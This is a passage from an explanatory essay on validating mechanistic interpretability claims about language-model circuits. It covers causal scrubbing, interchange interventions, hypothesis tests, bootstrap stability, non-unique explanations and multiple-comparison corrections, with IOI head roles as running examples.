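L_shuffled is the loss after randomly reassigning the correct answers. A score of 100% means the scrubbed model does as well as the intact one. For example, if the loss is 1.2 with shuffled answers, 0.4 for the scrubbed model and 0.2 for the intact model, the explanation scores 80%.

A high score is impressive only if the explanation makes specific claims. An explanation that contains only the input and the output permits no swaps, so it always recovers 100%.

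### Results for brackets and induction

Redwood Research first tested a small transformer that classifies strings of brackets as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced. The basic explanation was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 check that the string begins with an opening bracket and has as many opening brackets as closing ones, while head 2.1 checks that the nesting depth never becomes negative. Two further claims described how these heads get their information.

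| Explanation | Performance recovered |
|---|---|
| What the three heads compute | 93% |
| The same, plus the sources for heads 1.0 and 2.0 | 88% |
| The same, plus the sources for head 2.1 | 84% |
| All the claims together | 72% |

More detailed claims allow more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The test of the full explanation combined activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. A score of 72% under those conditions suggests that the explanation is roughly right but misses some pathways or misdescribes some features.

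The second test concerned induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. On the standard account, first-layer attention records which token came just before each position, and an induction head uses this record to find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. This account recovered only 35% of performance on text where induction is often useful.

Redwood Research then revised the explanation to let the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, use more information from the first layer at the current position, and take account of three first-layer heads that attend to repeats of the current token. The revised version recovered 86%. Ablating the induction heads would probably not have revealed the problem, because the model should get worse without them under either version.

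### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing cannot distinguish between two descriptions that sort the data in the same way, as Redwood Research acknowledges. For example, a researcher could test the label for S7 of head 9.6 by replacing each entity's S7 score with that of another entity chosen at random, and each action's with that of another action. If the entities in the prompts are all nouns and the actions all verbs, the label "separates nouns from verbs" allows the same swaps, so it must get the same causal scrubbing score.

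The score for such a test would also need a baseline. S7 is one direction in one head, so the model might perform well even if the label were useless. Shuffling the S7 scores among all tokens, regardless of category, would show how much performance drops when the scores no longer depend on the token.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) reports tests of causal scrubbing on small artificial programs whose workings were known. In one, the program added four digits in a particular order, and the researchers scrubbed 24 explanations that each proposed a different order. The correct explanation had a loss of 0, and the loss rose as the proposed order moved further from the correct one. The method therefore works as intended in simple cases.

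It failed on a program that adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1. A false explanation holds that the program ignores this number, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Real last number | Replacement | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 4 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of performance. The swaps improve some answers and worsen others, and these changes cancel out in the average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends checking the loss on individual examples, which would have revealed the mistake here, and being careful with models that perform poorly on the task. GPT-2 Small does well on IOI by the usual measure, but heads that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers, can cause a similar problem.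 An explanation that omits these heads may look better than it should, because scrubbing them removes their negative effect on performance.

A node in an explanation also stands for everything the matching part of the model does. If the explanation is "this part sorts a list", scrubbing cannot show which sorting method the part uses. A researcher who has one obvious method in mind can easily mistake a good score for evidence of that method.

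### Swaps that should change the answer

Most swaps in causal scrubbing should leave performance intact. Researchers can also make swaps that should change the answer and check whether it changes as the explanation predicts, which is the idea behind causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can translate the network's internal states into the algorithm's variables, and if interventions on the two have matching effects.

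*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a task whose input is two pairs of items. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. One possible algorithm uses two variables, L and R. L records whether the first two items are equal, and R does the same for the last two. The output is "true" when L and R agree.

| Run of the algorithm | Items | L | R | Output |
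|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | p, p, q, r | True | False | False |
| Source | s, t, u, u | False | True | False |
| Base, with L from the source | p, p, q, r | False | False | True |

To make the corresponding change in a network, a researcher performs an interchange intervention, patching the activations that supposedly represent L from the source run into the base run. If the explanation is right, the network should now answer "true". It normally answers "false" on both inputs, so merely transferring the source run's answer could not produce this result.

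Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm:

accuracy = matching answers / interventions tried

When there are two equally common answers, guessing scores about 50%.

A network may spread L over many neurons, so researchers use an alignment map, which rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap the numbers assigned to L and convert the list back into activations. DAS, the method Makelov and colleagues used on IOI, searches for a suitable map among rotations.

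### How six published circuits fared

Neither a recovery score nor an interchange accuracy has a natural threshold. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) instead uses statistical tests to check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether it contains everything the behaviour needs, and whether any of its connections are unnecessary. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that is rejected only if the data make it implausible.

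| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: the circuit preserves the behaviour | The circuit outscores the full model with a probability between 40% and 60% | Distance between the observed share and 50% |
| Independence: the behaviour is localised in the circuit | Without the circuit, the rest of the model has scores unrelated to the full model's | HSIC, a general measure of dependence, compared with its values after shuffling |
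| Minimality: the circuit has no unnecessary connections | Removing a given connection has more effect than removing over 90% of useless ones | Share of useless connections with a smaller effect |

In all three tests, the null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes if the data do not reject that hypothesis. To test minimality, Shi and colleagues needed examples of useless connections, so they added random paths to the circuit and assumed that these contributed nothing. They also corrected for testing many connections.

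Researchers applied the tests to two synthetic circuits, which a program had written directly into a transformer's weights, and four circuits discovered in trained models. One of the four, the docstring circuit, predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation.

| Circuit | Prompts where it outscored the model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | None (always tied) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
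| Induction | 3% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | 10% | Fail | Fail | Unclear |
| IOI | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The paper's main results list the docstring circuit as minimal, but an appendix reports that it fails the minimality test, with fewer than half of its connections differing significantly from useless ones. The paper treats the synthetic circuits as equivalent to the model because of how they were built, since the equivalence test cannot handle a circuit that ties with the model on every prompt.

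The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit can fail by scoring slightly lower on every prompt, yet pass by scoring far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest. Passing a test isn't conclusive either, because small datasets make any null hypothesis harder to reject. The induction circuit passed the independence test on a dataset of 40 text sequences, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real faults.

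The discovered circuits do better in comparisons with random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The other two significantly outperformed random circuits containing up to 30% of it. Removing any of the four circuits also did more damage than removing random connections from outside it.

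Still, some of the circuits are larger than they need to be. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections in the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. They also found that removing either circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement activations came from altered prompts. This result is a good reason not to judge a circuit only by the harm its removal causes.

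These tests concern which connections belong to a circuit, so a circuit could pass all of them even if every head in it were labeled with the wrong role. Causal scrubbing and interchange interventions come closer to testing roles, because they depend on what each node is supposed to represent.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Even a perfect score leaves open whether a different explanation would score equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check a very large number of explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. At least two different algorithms do this:

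| A | B | A or B | Not both | A but not B | B but not A | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first algorithm computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks whether both are true. The second computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks whether either is true. They give the same answers but have different intermediate steps.

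Méloux and colleagues searched the network for places where each algorithm could be located. They found 159 with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In a second search, they found 85 circuits within the network that compute XOR on their own. These circuits had an average of about 536 consistent ways each to assign logical operations to their neurons, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

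A neuron can fit several descriptions because the researcher has to decide which of its values count as 0 and which as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. It computes "A or B" if values above 0.5 count as 1, and "A and B" if only values above 1.5 do.

The total probably overstates the variety of circuits, since two circuits count as different even if one is the other plus an unneeded connection. But the two algorithms in the table describe different intermediate computations in the network, and perfect interchange accuracy was not enough to choose between them.

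As the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, at least up to four operations. Language models are much larger than these networks but also learn many more tasks, so the number of explanations for GPT-2 Small can't be predicted confidently from these results. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers alone.

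*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies, by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues, that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right and that differences in method had made them impossible to compare directly. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can record replications, criticisms and negative results. This would help people notice such conflicts sooner, but deciding between rival explanations would still take new experiments.

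### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues proved that the problem becomes extreme when researchers place no limits on the alignment map. Under five assumptions, some map gives any algorithm for a task perfect interchange accuracy on any network that solves it:

- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
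- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one spare neuron in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs the map layer by layer. Because every input produces distinct activations, the map can work like a lookup table that identifies the input, computes the value of the algorithm's variable, and writes that value in its assigned place. The spare neuron stores the other information the map needs. After an intervention, the map converts the altered list into activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

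The map therefore contains the algorithm whether or not the network uses it, just as a long enough codebook can turn any book into any message.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that don't. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the IOI task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name was the first or the second of the two. When the map was a flexible neural network, interchange accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights. In the two smallest models, which couldn't do the task before or after training, interchange accuracy was lower after full training than before it.

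Flexible maps do not always succeed. In the equality task, accuracy for one of the algorithms stayed near 50% with every kind of map, probably because the map network was too small. In an additional IOI experiment, accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on others. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists for the inputs in question, not that a search on limited data will find one that works on new inputs.

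Researchers can make the test informative again by restricting the map, for example to rotations. In the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy with a rotation followed the model's own success at IOI during training, whereas accuracy with a flexible map was almost perfect from the start. Researchers can also use new names in the final test, which helps to rule out memorised answers, and repeat the search on a network with random weights to see how much of the accuracy comes from the search itself.

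Each of these restrictions has problems. A rotation may miss a variable that the network encodes in a more complicated way. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can learn part of the task. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They recommend rotations when there is independent reason to think the network represents the relevant features linearly, as directions or flat subspaces.

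The labels for head 9.6 are less vulnerable to this problem. The head's weights determine S7, so researchers cannot adjust the direction to make an intervention work. An interchange test that used S7 exactly as the SVD provides it would therefore be fairly demanding. However, researchers still choose S7 from 64 directions and decide how to word its label.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

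Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a model, in which case it doesn't matter if more than one passes. There is a precedent in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics start from different quantities and make the same predictions. On this view, calling head 9.6 a name mover is a useful way to predict what happens when somebody changes the head's input or removes the head.

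This is reasonable as long as the rival explanations match on everything the user cares about. The two XOR algorithms give the same answers but compute different intermediate values, so they imply different ways of changing the network. A researcher who only wants to predict the network's normal output can use either. Someone who wants to alter one step needs to know more, and someone who uses an explanation outside the conditions of the test has no assurance that it still holds.

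Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a trained network contains a definite, ideal explanation of its own behaviour, consisting of the internal structures it has learned. They distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to match the model's outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's activations.

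The distinction explains why a circuit's faithfulness score can't support role claims by itself. But comparing an explanation's steps with a network's activations requires a translation between them. Sutter and colleagues show that a flexible enough translation can make almost any explanation match, and the XOR explanations matched at every step even with quite simple translations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ideal explanation is unique. The network's exact arithmetic is unique, but people want a short description of it, and several may fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a given person depends on that person's concepts and purposes.

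Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, are more concerned with which conclusions each kind of evidence allows. They ask researchers to treat the choice of unit, such as a head or a direction, as a hypothesis, and to keep four claims apart:

- A component contains some information.
- The model uses that information.
- The component performs a particular operation on it.
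- Several components depend on each other in a particular way.

They add that every result depends partly on how it was measured, and that researchers should look for what stays the same across tasks, training runs and models.

Their example of the last claim comes from experiments on mice preparing a movement. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. Comparing the two results showed that each side could restore the other, which neither experiment could have shown alone. Testing the backup name movers requires the same kind of comparison, between removing some of the heads that can copy the name and removing all of them.

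The proposal by Hu and colleagues does not provide thresholds or a way to choose between explanations that pass every test. But their advice to look for what stays the same suggests that when several explanations pass, researchers can claim only what those explanations have in common. For head 9.6, researchers could probably still claim that it "copies the name it attends to", but not that it "uses S7 to separate entities from actions", as long as "separates nouns from verbs" fits the same evidence.

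## Sampling error: how much the evidence varies with the prompts

The prompts are the easiest thing to vary. A head's measured effect on a task is an average over the prompts the researcher used, and other prompts would have given a different average. If the difference is large, a claim about the head's role may be due to the choice of prompts, and running a causal test once will not reveal this, even if the test is well designed.

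### How many prompts an average needs

Patching a component gives one effect for each prompt, the patched metric minus the clean one. A claim such as "the IOI task depends on head 9.6" is about the average effect over all IOI prompts. Researchers can't run them all, so they estimate this average, μ, from a sample of n prompts.

The standard deviation σ describes how much the effect varies from prompt to prompt. Dividing it by the size of the average gives the coefficient of variation (CV), and dividing it by √n gives the standard error, which is roughly how far the sample average tends to fall from the true one:

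CV = σ / |μ|

standard error = σ / √n

relative standard error = CV / √n

The last formula gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen precision, n = (CV / relative standard error)².

| Coefficient of variation | Prompts for a 10% relative standard error | Prompts for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 400 | 1,600 |

With a relative standard error of 10%, the usual 95% interval extends about 20% on either side of the estimate. An estimated effect of −0.8 would then have an interval from about −0.96 to −0.64, which is narrow enough to show that the head matters.

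Ranking components takes far more data. Suppose two heads have true effects of 1.00 and 0.95, each with a CV of 0.5. If their effects vary independently, it takes about 760 prompts for the difference between them to reach two standard errors. Fewer prompts are needed if the two effects rise and fall together on the same prompts.

The formulas also assume that the prompts are independent, but IOI prompts come from only 15 templates. If a tenth of the variance in an effect comes from differences between templates, 1,000 prompts spread evenly over the 15 estimate the effect about as precisely as 130 independent ones. More prompts from the same templates could not raise that number above 150.

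Sampling error matters little for some labels. The scores S7 of head 9.6 gives to entities average 3.52 with a standard deviation of 1.42 (a CV of 0.40), so about 16 independent scores would reduce the standard error to 10% of the average. Sampling error matters more for the claim that S20 of head 10.0 favors the indirect object. If chance is 50%, a rate of 54% is less than one standard error above chance on 100 prompts and about 2.5 standard errors above it on 1,000.

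### Resampling the prompts

The formula for the standard error works for an average, but there is no such simple formula for a whole circuit. The bootstrap works for both. A researcher draws n prompts at random from the original n, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some prompts appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The researcher repeats the analysis on many such datasets and looks at how much the results differ. Here are three resamples of five invented effects:

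| Dataset | Effects | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.80 |
| Resample 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 0.76 |
| Resample 2 | 0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Resample 3 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.68 |

Researchers often compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit contains connections A, B, C and D and another contains B, C, D and E, the index is 3/5, or 0.6. If two circuits of equal size have an index of 0.8, each shares 89% of its connections with the other.

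### How much discovered circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) applied these ideas to automated circuit discovery, in which a program scores every connection in a model and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The paper studied GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2-1B and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement, in which the model must match a verb to a singular or plural noun.

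They first measured exact effects in GPT-2 Small. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often close to half its mean, a CV of about 0.5. Exact measurement takes two runs per connection per prompt. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 connections between its components, so 100 prompts would require about 6.5 million runs.

Most researchers therefore use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP). It multiplies the change in a connection's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a very small change in that activation. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the clean and altered inputs. With EAP, the CV was often above 1, so the approximation needs at least four times as many prompts as exact measurement for the same relative precision.

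More prompts reduce random error, but they don't correct an approximation that is wrong on average. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared gradient estimates with the measured effects of removing each of the six layers of Pythia-70M. The correlation was 0.05 for the simple gradient method and 0.98 for a version that averages gradients along a path. Although the comparison used only eight stretches of text, the gap is large enough to take seriously.

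To see how these errors affect circuits, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard made 100 bootstrap datasets and ran EAP-IG on each. The table gives the average Jaccard index between pairs of the resulting circuits.

| Task | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2-1B | Llama 3.2-1B, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Greater-Than | not listed | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

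The overall mean was 0.561, which means that circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Selection makes the circuits vary more than the scores do, because a tiny change in the score of a connection near the cutoff can add it to the circuit or remove it, and each addition or removal counts in full however small the score change was.

The mean index was 0.799 for circuits from paraphrased prompts and 0.790 for circuits from newly generated datasets. Méloux and colleagues take this to suggest that the general mechanism is more robust than its individual connections. But the bootstrap is supposed to imitate drawing new data, and oddly, the circuits from new data were much more stable than the bootstrap circuits. On IOI, the Llama 3.2-1B circuits also disagreed with the full model on 66% of inputs in the bootstrap runs, compared with 15% in the runs with new datasets. The two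 sets of runs probably differed in something besides the resampling, so the comparison is weak evidence that wording matters less than sampling.

Changing the method's settings sometimes had even larger effects. In the instruction-trained model on Greater-Than, two configurations produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections with a Jaccard index of 0.086, which implies that they shared three connections. On IOI, an index of 0.071 between circuits of nine and six connections implies that they shared just one. However, these IOI circuits were already poor explanations, because they disagreed with the full model on about 69% or more of inputs.

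Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report stability. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Only one of the eight values in the table exceeds 0.8. Small circuits have difficulty meeting this threshold, since replacing one connection out of six lowers the index to 5/7, or 0.71. A procedure that always returned the whole model would score 1, so the index means little without the circuit's size and faithfulness.

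They also list several caveats. They tested only EAP and its variants, on three tasks with fairly clear rules, and measured exact effects only in GPT-2 Small. The Jaccard index gives every connection equal weight, so it could miss a core of connections that stays stable while the rest change. Instability is consistent with non-identifiability, meaning that several explanations fit equally well, but doesn't prove it, because some of the variation may come from small samples and rough approximations.

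Later work supports this last caveat. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) changed how EAP-IG weights its gradients, multiplying each one by how far the activation moves at that step. Circuits from different samples of 1,000 prompts then overlapped at least as much as before. They also found variation that a better estimator can't remove. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits for individual subject-verb prompts fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. Even a precise average over both groups may describe neither.

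### Different connections, similar behaviour

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits with different connections also behave differently. In their main task, the model sees a sequence of unrelated words "A B C D", some other words and then "A B C", and should copy "D" from the earlier sequence. They built separate datasets from words in four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They drew data three times for each of these five conditions and obtained one circuit per draw in each of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), for a total of 75 circuits.

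ACDC produced the circuits by removing connections one at a time whenever doing so barely changed the output. In the largest model, the average Jaccard index was 0.385 for two circuits from the same band and 0.366 for two from different bands. By the 0.8 guideline, these circuits are very unstable.

The circuits behaved much more consistently. When Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on data from another draw of the same band, its accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original on average. They also started with the connections that appeared in all five conditions and added those found only in one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on that band and by 73.3 on the other conditions. Connections that looked specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common words.

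A further test swapped activations at the last token position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped activation at least 94% of the time, as it did for swaps within a band.

A method that never detects different mechanisms would produce the same results, so Makou and colleagues also trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue meant the network should copy from the prompt, and another meant it should use a memorised table. Six learned both rules and used separate components for them, which the researchers confirmed by ablation before looking for circuits. In all six, the procedure met detection criteria fixed in advance, and connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

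"Interchangeable" still slightly overstates the main result. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92% on common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. They studied one family of models and two tasks, with fewer tests on the second task, subject-verb agreement. ACDC keeps or removes each connection at all token positions together, so it could miss cases where a connection is used at different positions for different bands.

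Together with the bootstrap results, this study suggests that a mechanism can be stable even when the list of parts found changes. If either of two connections can carry the same information, the discovery procedure may keep one for one sample of prompts and the other for another, although the model works the same way on both. But this inference depends on testing what the circuits do. In the four larger models, the ACDC circuits answered 88–96% of prompts correctly, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size answered 2–15%. When a circuit can't perform the task, as with many of the Llama circuits on IOI, there is no reason to assume that the mechanism is stable while the connections change.

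### What an evaluation keeps

How good a circuit appears also depends on which parts of the network the researcher leaves running during the test. For example, head A might send its output to heads B, C and D, while the circuit includes only the connection from A to B.

| Evaluation | B receives | C and D receive |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-level | A's normal output | A's output on a corrupted prompt |
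| Source-level | A's normal output | A's normal output |

Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections, while source-level evaluation keeps everything a component sends out if at least one of its connections is in the circuit. Makou and colleagues compared the two on the core of connections shared by all five conditions. Source-level accuracy was 22 percentage points higher than edge-level accuracy in the smallest model and 85 points higher in the largest, where the core scored 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level.

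The faithfulness test of the IOI circuit kept whole heads and all the MLP layers, so it was closer to source-level evaluation. Such a test can support the claim that the listed heads are enough for the task, but it is weak evidence that the S-inhibition heads affect the output through their specific connections to the name movers.

### Variation from the researcher's choices

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, disputes the idea that structural differences between circuits are mostly harmless. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of published settings for GPT-2 Small on IOI, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of its connections. Their behaviour agreed about 60% of the time, which is barely more than chance (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

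Both numbers are weaker evidence of a problem than they look. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections, and the median size was 200. A circuit of 10 connections can't have a Jaccard index above 0.05 with one of 200, even if the larger circuit contains all 10. Kappa can be near zero even when agreement is high, because highly accurate circuits are likely to agree often by chance. In the study by Makou and colleagues, kappa was also near zero for same-band pairs, although circuit pairs in the four larger models agreed on 78–93% of prompts. The raw agreement of 60% is better evidence that many of Mahale's circuits behave differently. Just over half of those circuits came from a metric that scores the damage done by removing a circuit, which does not require the circuit to work by itself.

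The prompts mattered much less than the settings. Mahale used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how many components were involved, and the statements for two circuits differed 73% of the time. Fixing the random sample of prompts lowered this rate by less than 0.1 percentage points, while fixing the metric lowered it by 14 points. A bootstrap that varies only the prompts can therefore make a result look much more certain than it is.

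One response is to keep only the connections that appear under many settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) combined circuits from 25 configurations and found that 625 connections, or 2.5%, appeared in all of them. On average, these had about 70 times as much influence as connections that appeared in only one. But the correlation between a connection's stability and the measured effect of ablating it was only 0.29, so stability is an imperfect guide to importance.

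Role labels depend on such choices too. Makou and colleagues labelled heads automatically from their attention weights. For example, a head could count as a previous token head if its average attention to the preceding token exceeded 0.20. Halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7–35% of the labels. Broader conclusions were less sensitive to the thresholds. Previous token heads were overrepresented in the shared core under every threshold tried, although the result was not always statistically significant. A claim about one head near a cutoff is therefore less reliable than a claim about the group.

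### Fixing the bar before the analysis

Researchers have so many choices that they can easily settle on the settings, threshold or wording that makes a result look good, often without noticing. Fixing these in advance prevents this. McCann did so in a study of a two-layer transformer that reads sequences of brackets, tracks how deeply they are nested and checks whether they are valid. The explanation consisted of the trained network's own weights, with a role assigned to each part, and had to meet four numerical criteria.

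| Measure | Bar | Result for the same network | Results for four other training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the correct outputs | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174 | 0.000024 to 0.00019 |
| Largest average squared difference in weights | Below 0.001 | 0 | 0.26 to 0.30 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured patching effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9996 | 0.52 to 0.69 |
| Correlation of predicted and measured ablation effects | Above 0.99 | 0.9997 | Same measurement as above |

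The original network met three of the four thresholds, but McCann acknowledges that it could not have failed them. The explanation used the network's own weights, so the weights had to match, and the method for predicting effects is mathematically equivalent to measuring them. Only the KL divergence test was informative, and the network failed it with a divergence of 0.000174, 1.74 times the threshold. Without a threshold set in advance, a researcher might have called that value "close to zero" and reported a success.

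Networks from other training runs usually produced nearly the same answers as the original network, but the original's component effects did not predict theirs well enough. McCann therefore looked for differences in how the networks arrange their internal representations.

However, setting a bar in advance does not fix a weak test, and none of the four bars depends on the role labels. If McCann had swapped the names of the "depth-counter" and "family-matcher" heads, every number in the table would have stayed the same.

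### Testing on new prompts

A researcher who uses the same prompts to find a component and to test it will usually overestimate its effect. Suppose that all 64 directions of a head have a true effect of zero, and that each estimate has a standard error of 0.1. The largest of the 64 estimates will typically exceed 0.2 by chance. On new prompts, the estimate for that direction will usually be closer to zero.

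*ObserverBench* (2026), which tests how well researchers can predict the effects of interventions, used held-out prompts and set a minimum accuracy in advance. In its copying task, the language model Qwen had to choose the right answer from three candidates at least 95% of the time. Qwen reached 92.97%, so the researchers stopped before looking at any attention or intervention results. They then designed a new version that used only prompts on which Qwen chose correctly by a clear margin, and divided 1,536 of these into separate sets for finding attention heads, confirming them and final testing.

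The new version narrowed the question to which heads help when Qwen already ranks the right candidate first, so it can't show how Qwen handles the task in general. Across the unfiltered prompts, Qwen ranked the right answer first among all tokens only 24% of the time. The researchers recorded their plans in a private repository, which they acknowledge is weaker than registering them with an independent body.

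### Correcting for many tests

When researchers test many directions, some can match by chance even on held-out prompts. The common correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, but this discards many real findings along with the false ones. When a few mistakes are tolerable, researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those they accept.

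The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting m p-values from smallest to largest and comparing the one in position k with (k/m) × q, where q is the acceptable rate. It accepts every result up to the last one that falls below its limit. With five tests and q = 0.05:

| Position | p-value | Limit | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.03 | Yes |
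| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

Four results would count as significant without a correction, but only one would if the 0.05 threshold were divided by five. Makou and colleagues used this procedure for 160 tests of how their circuits behaved, and 38 remained significant. At a rate of 5%, we might expect about two of those 38 to be false, assuming the tests are independent or related in ways the procedure allows.

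*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) uses a different method, called knockoffs. For each feature, it creates an artificial counterpart that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but no connection of its own to the task. A real feature counts as a discovery only if it predicts the task's labels sufficiently better than its counterpart. The study reports 129 discoveries, of which at most 10% are false, but this limit applies to the average over many repetitions, so any one list could contain a higher share. The discoveries also show only that the features are associated with the labels, not that the model uses them.

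These precautions would take little work in the proposed deletion test of S7. A researcher could use ten of the 15 IOI templates to choose the direction, the wording of its label and a minimum effect, such as a 10% fall in the head's direct contribution to the logit difference. They would keep the other five templates only for the final test, and apply a false discovery correction if they make claims about several of the 64 directions. The bootstrap should resample whole templates, since resampling single prompts would treat near-copies of the same sentence as independent evidence. The interval would be rough with only five templates, so it would be worth writing some new ones.

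## Whether a role holds on other tasks and prompts

New IOI templates would still mention two people, one of them twice, and stop where a name should come next. On such prompts, a head that copies any suitable earlier token behaves the same as a head that copies only names, because a name is the only sensible thing to copy. The label "name mover" may therefore reflect the task more than the head's general function.

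### When the task supplies the label

A head that favours the right answer on one version of a task may not do so on a similar version. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on lines of code that needed one, two, three or four closing parentheses. Each of the four possible answers is a single token. A head counted as accurate on one of these four versions if its output favoured the right token over the other three on at least 70% of prompts. In GPT-2 Small, 11 heads were accurate on exactly one version, one head was accurate on two, and none were accurate on three or four.

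Accuracy on one version can't distinguish counting open parentheses from a fixed preference, because a head that always favours ")))" is right whenever three are needed and wrong otherwise. Testing only the version with three might therefore have made some of these heads appear to count. The evidence for counting is much stronger for one of the 1,024 heads in CodeLlama-7b, which was accurate on all four versions. It scored nearly 100%, better than the full model's 96%, and attended mainly to the first function name whose parenthesis was still open.

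### What a suite of tests should vary

Each kind of change can expose a different mistake in a label:

| What changes | Example | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Content words | Rare names, or places instead of people | The component responds only to common first names |
| Wording | "handed a drink over to" | The component depends on one phrase |
| Sentence structure | Extra words between two related words | The component follows position |
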